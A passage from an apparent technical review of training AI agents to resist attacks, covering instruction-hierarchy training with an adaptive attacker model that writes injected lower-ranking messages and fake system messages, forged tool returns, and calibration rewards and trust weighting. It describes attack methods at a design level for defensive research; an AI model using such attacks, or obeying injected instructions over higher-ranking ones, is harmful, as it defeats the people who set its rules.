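They define the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the role at rank i would accept. Starting with the system message and working down, the set of permitted responses changes as follows:

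Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If a user asks for an answer in Spanish, the permitted responses narrow to Spanish ones that keep the PIN secret. If the user asks the model to print the PIN, no permitted response can satisfy the request, so the model should ignore it.

As in the OpenAI exercises described earlier, a short program checks whether the model followed the higher-ranking instruction. A second model, without safety training, writes the lower-ranking message as an attack. It tries the attack on the current version of the model in training, reads the program's result and revises, up to a fixed number of attempts. As the model in training improves, earlier attacks stop working, so the attacker has to find ones that are harder to resist. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, some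 exercises contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing those earns no reward.

OpenAI applied this training to GPT-5 mini. Averaged over 16 tests, the share of responses that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The improvement extended to attacks and tasks that were not in the training data, including a fake system message that gave the attacker authority. Scores on science and mathematics questions did not fall, but the model did worse in ordinary conversation. Graders preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's older o1 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a measure of users' stylistic preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The model also did not get better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages.

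The attacking model itself stays fixed, whereas OpenAI later trained GPT-Red to attack. Neither kind of attacker will necessarily find every family of forgery.

Hierarchy training does not address false information, because a wrong fact doesn't conflict with anyone's instructions, but developers could adapt the method. An attacking model would write false tool returns that fool the current version of the model, and a program would check the final answer against a known truth. Training would also include a steady supply of accurate returns, to penalize a model for ignoring its tools. *Agents' Overreliance* used false returns written in advance, and Chen and colleagues used random noise. *IH-Challenge* used an adaptive attacker, but only for conflicts between instructions. None of the three combined false returns with an adaptive attacker.

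### Confidence in an answer and trust in a source

Another line of work trains agents to report how likely their answers are to be right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, first measured how tools affect a small model's stated confidence when its answers are wrong. On HotpotQA, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 85.9% without tools to 96.7% after reinforcement learning with a search tool. On mathematics problems from MATH-500, it fell from 97.1% to 89.0% after similar training with a code executor. The researchers suggest that the results differ because failed programs produce error messages, while a search nearly always returns some text, and the agent mistakes finding text for finding the answer.

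They then trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with rewards that depend on both correctness and stated confidence, q. One version, based on a standard measure called the Brier score, is

reward = y - λ(q - y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is p, it earns most on average by stating q = p, so honesty pays. But with λ = 1, an honest model earns p² on average. Raising its chance on a hard question from 5% to 10% then earns it only 0.0075 more, compared with 0.05 under a reward for correctness alone. That may explain what happened in training. On one set of questions, the smallest model's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

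The researchers' preferred reward separates right answers from wrong ones:

correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 - (1-q)²)

wrong answer: -β₂q²

When β₁ and β₂ both equal β, stating q = p again maximizes the average reward, which is then p + βp². Any gain in accuracy therefore raises the average reward at least as much as it would under the plain reward. With this version, the same model had an accuracy of 45.5% and a calibration error of 0.303. On a set of questions unlike those in training, calibration error also fell in all three models, with little change in accuracy. In the 7B model, for example, the error fell from 0.441 to 0.150.

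An agent can be well calibrated in this sense while deferring completely to a tool. If its search tool is right 90% of the time, an agent that copies every result and states 90% confidence will be perfectly calibrated over many questions, yet its adoption rate for false results will be 100%. If an attacker forges a result, the agent will repeat it and still report 90% confidence. Calibrated reliance would require the agent to judge how much to trust each result, which a reward based only on the final answer and its stated confidence doesn't directly measure.

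Developers can also estimate confidence from outside the model. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict whether an agent's run will succeed. The predictor uses 48 features of the probabilities the agent gave its own words, such as how they changed from step to step. On a set of very hard exam questions, its calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. But it ranked a successful run above a failed one only 64% of the time, so much of the improvement must come from having learned that success on these questions is rare. The method might also miss the error when an agent copies a plausible forgery and gives its words consistently high probabilities.

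Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, come closer to calibrating trust in a source, though the source is the reward signal during training rather than a tool. Their learner keeps a trust weight, w, between 0 and 1, that scales each update:

new parameters = old parameters - η × w × gradient

Here η is the usual step size. The learner sets w by monitoring its own behavior, including how erratically its choices shift, and needs no labels marking which rewards are false. When the researchers corrupted the rewards, average trust fell and then leveled off above zero. It recovered gradually after the corruption stopped. The researchers do not claim that the method would work against an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker might mislead the learner without disturbing the signals it monitors.
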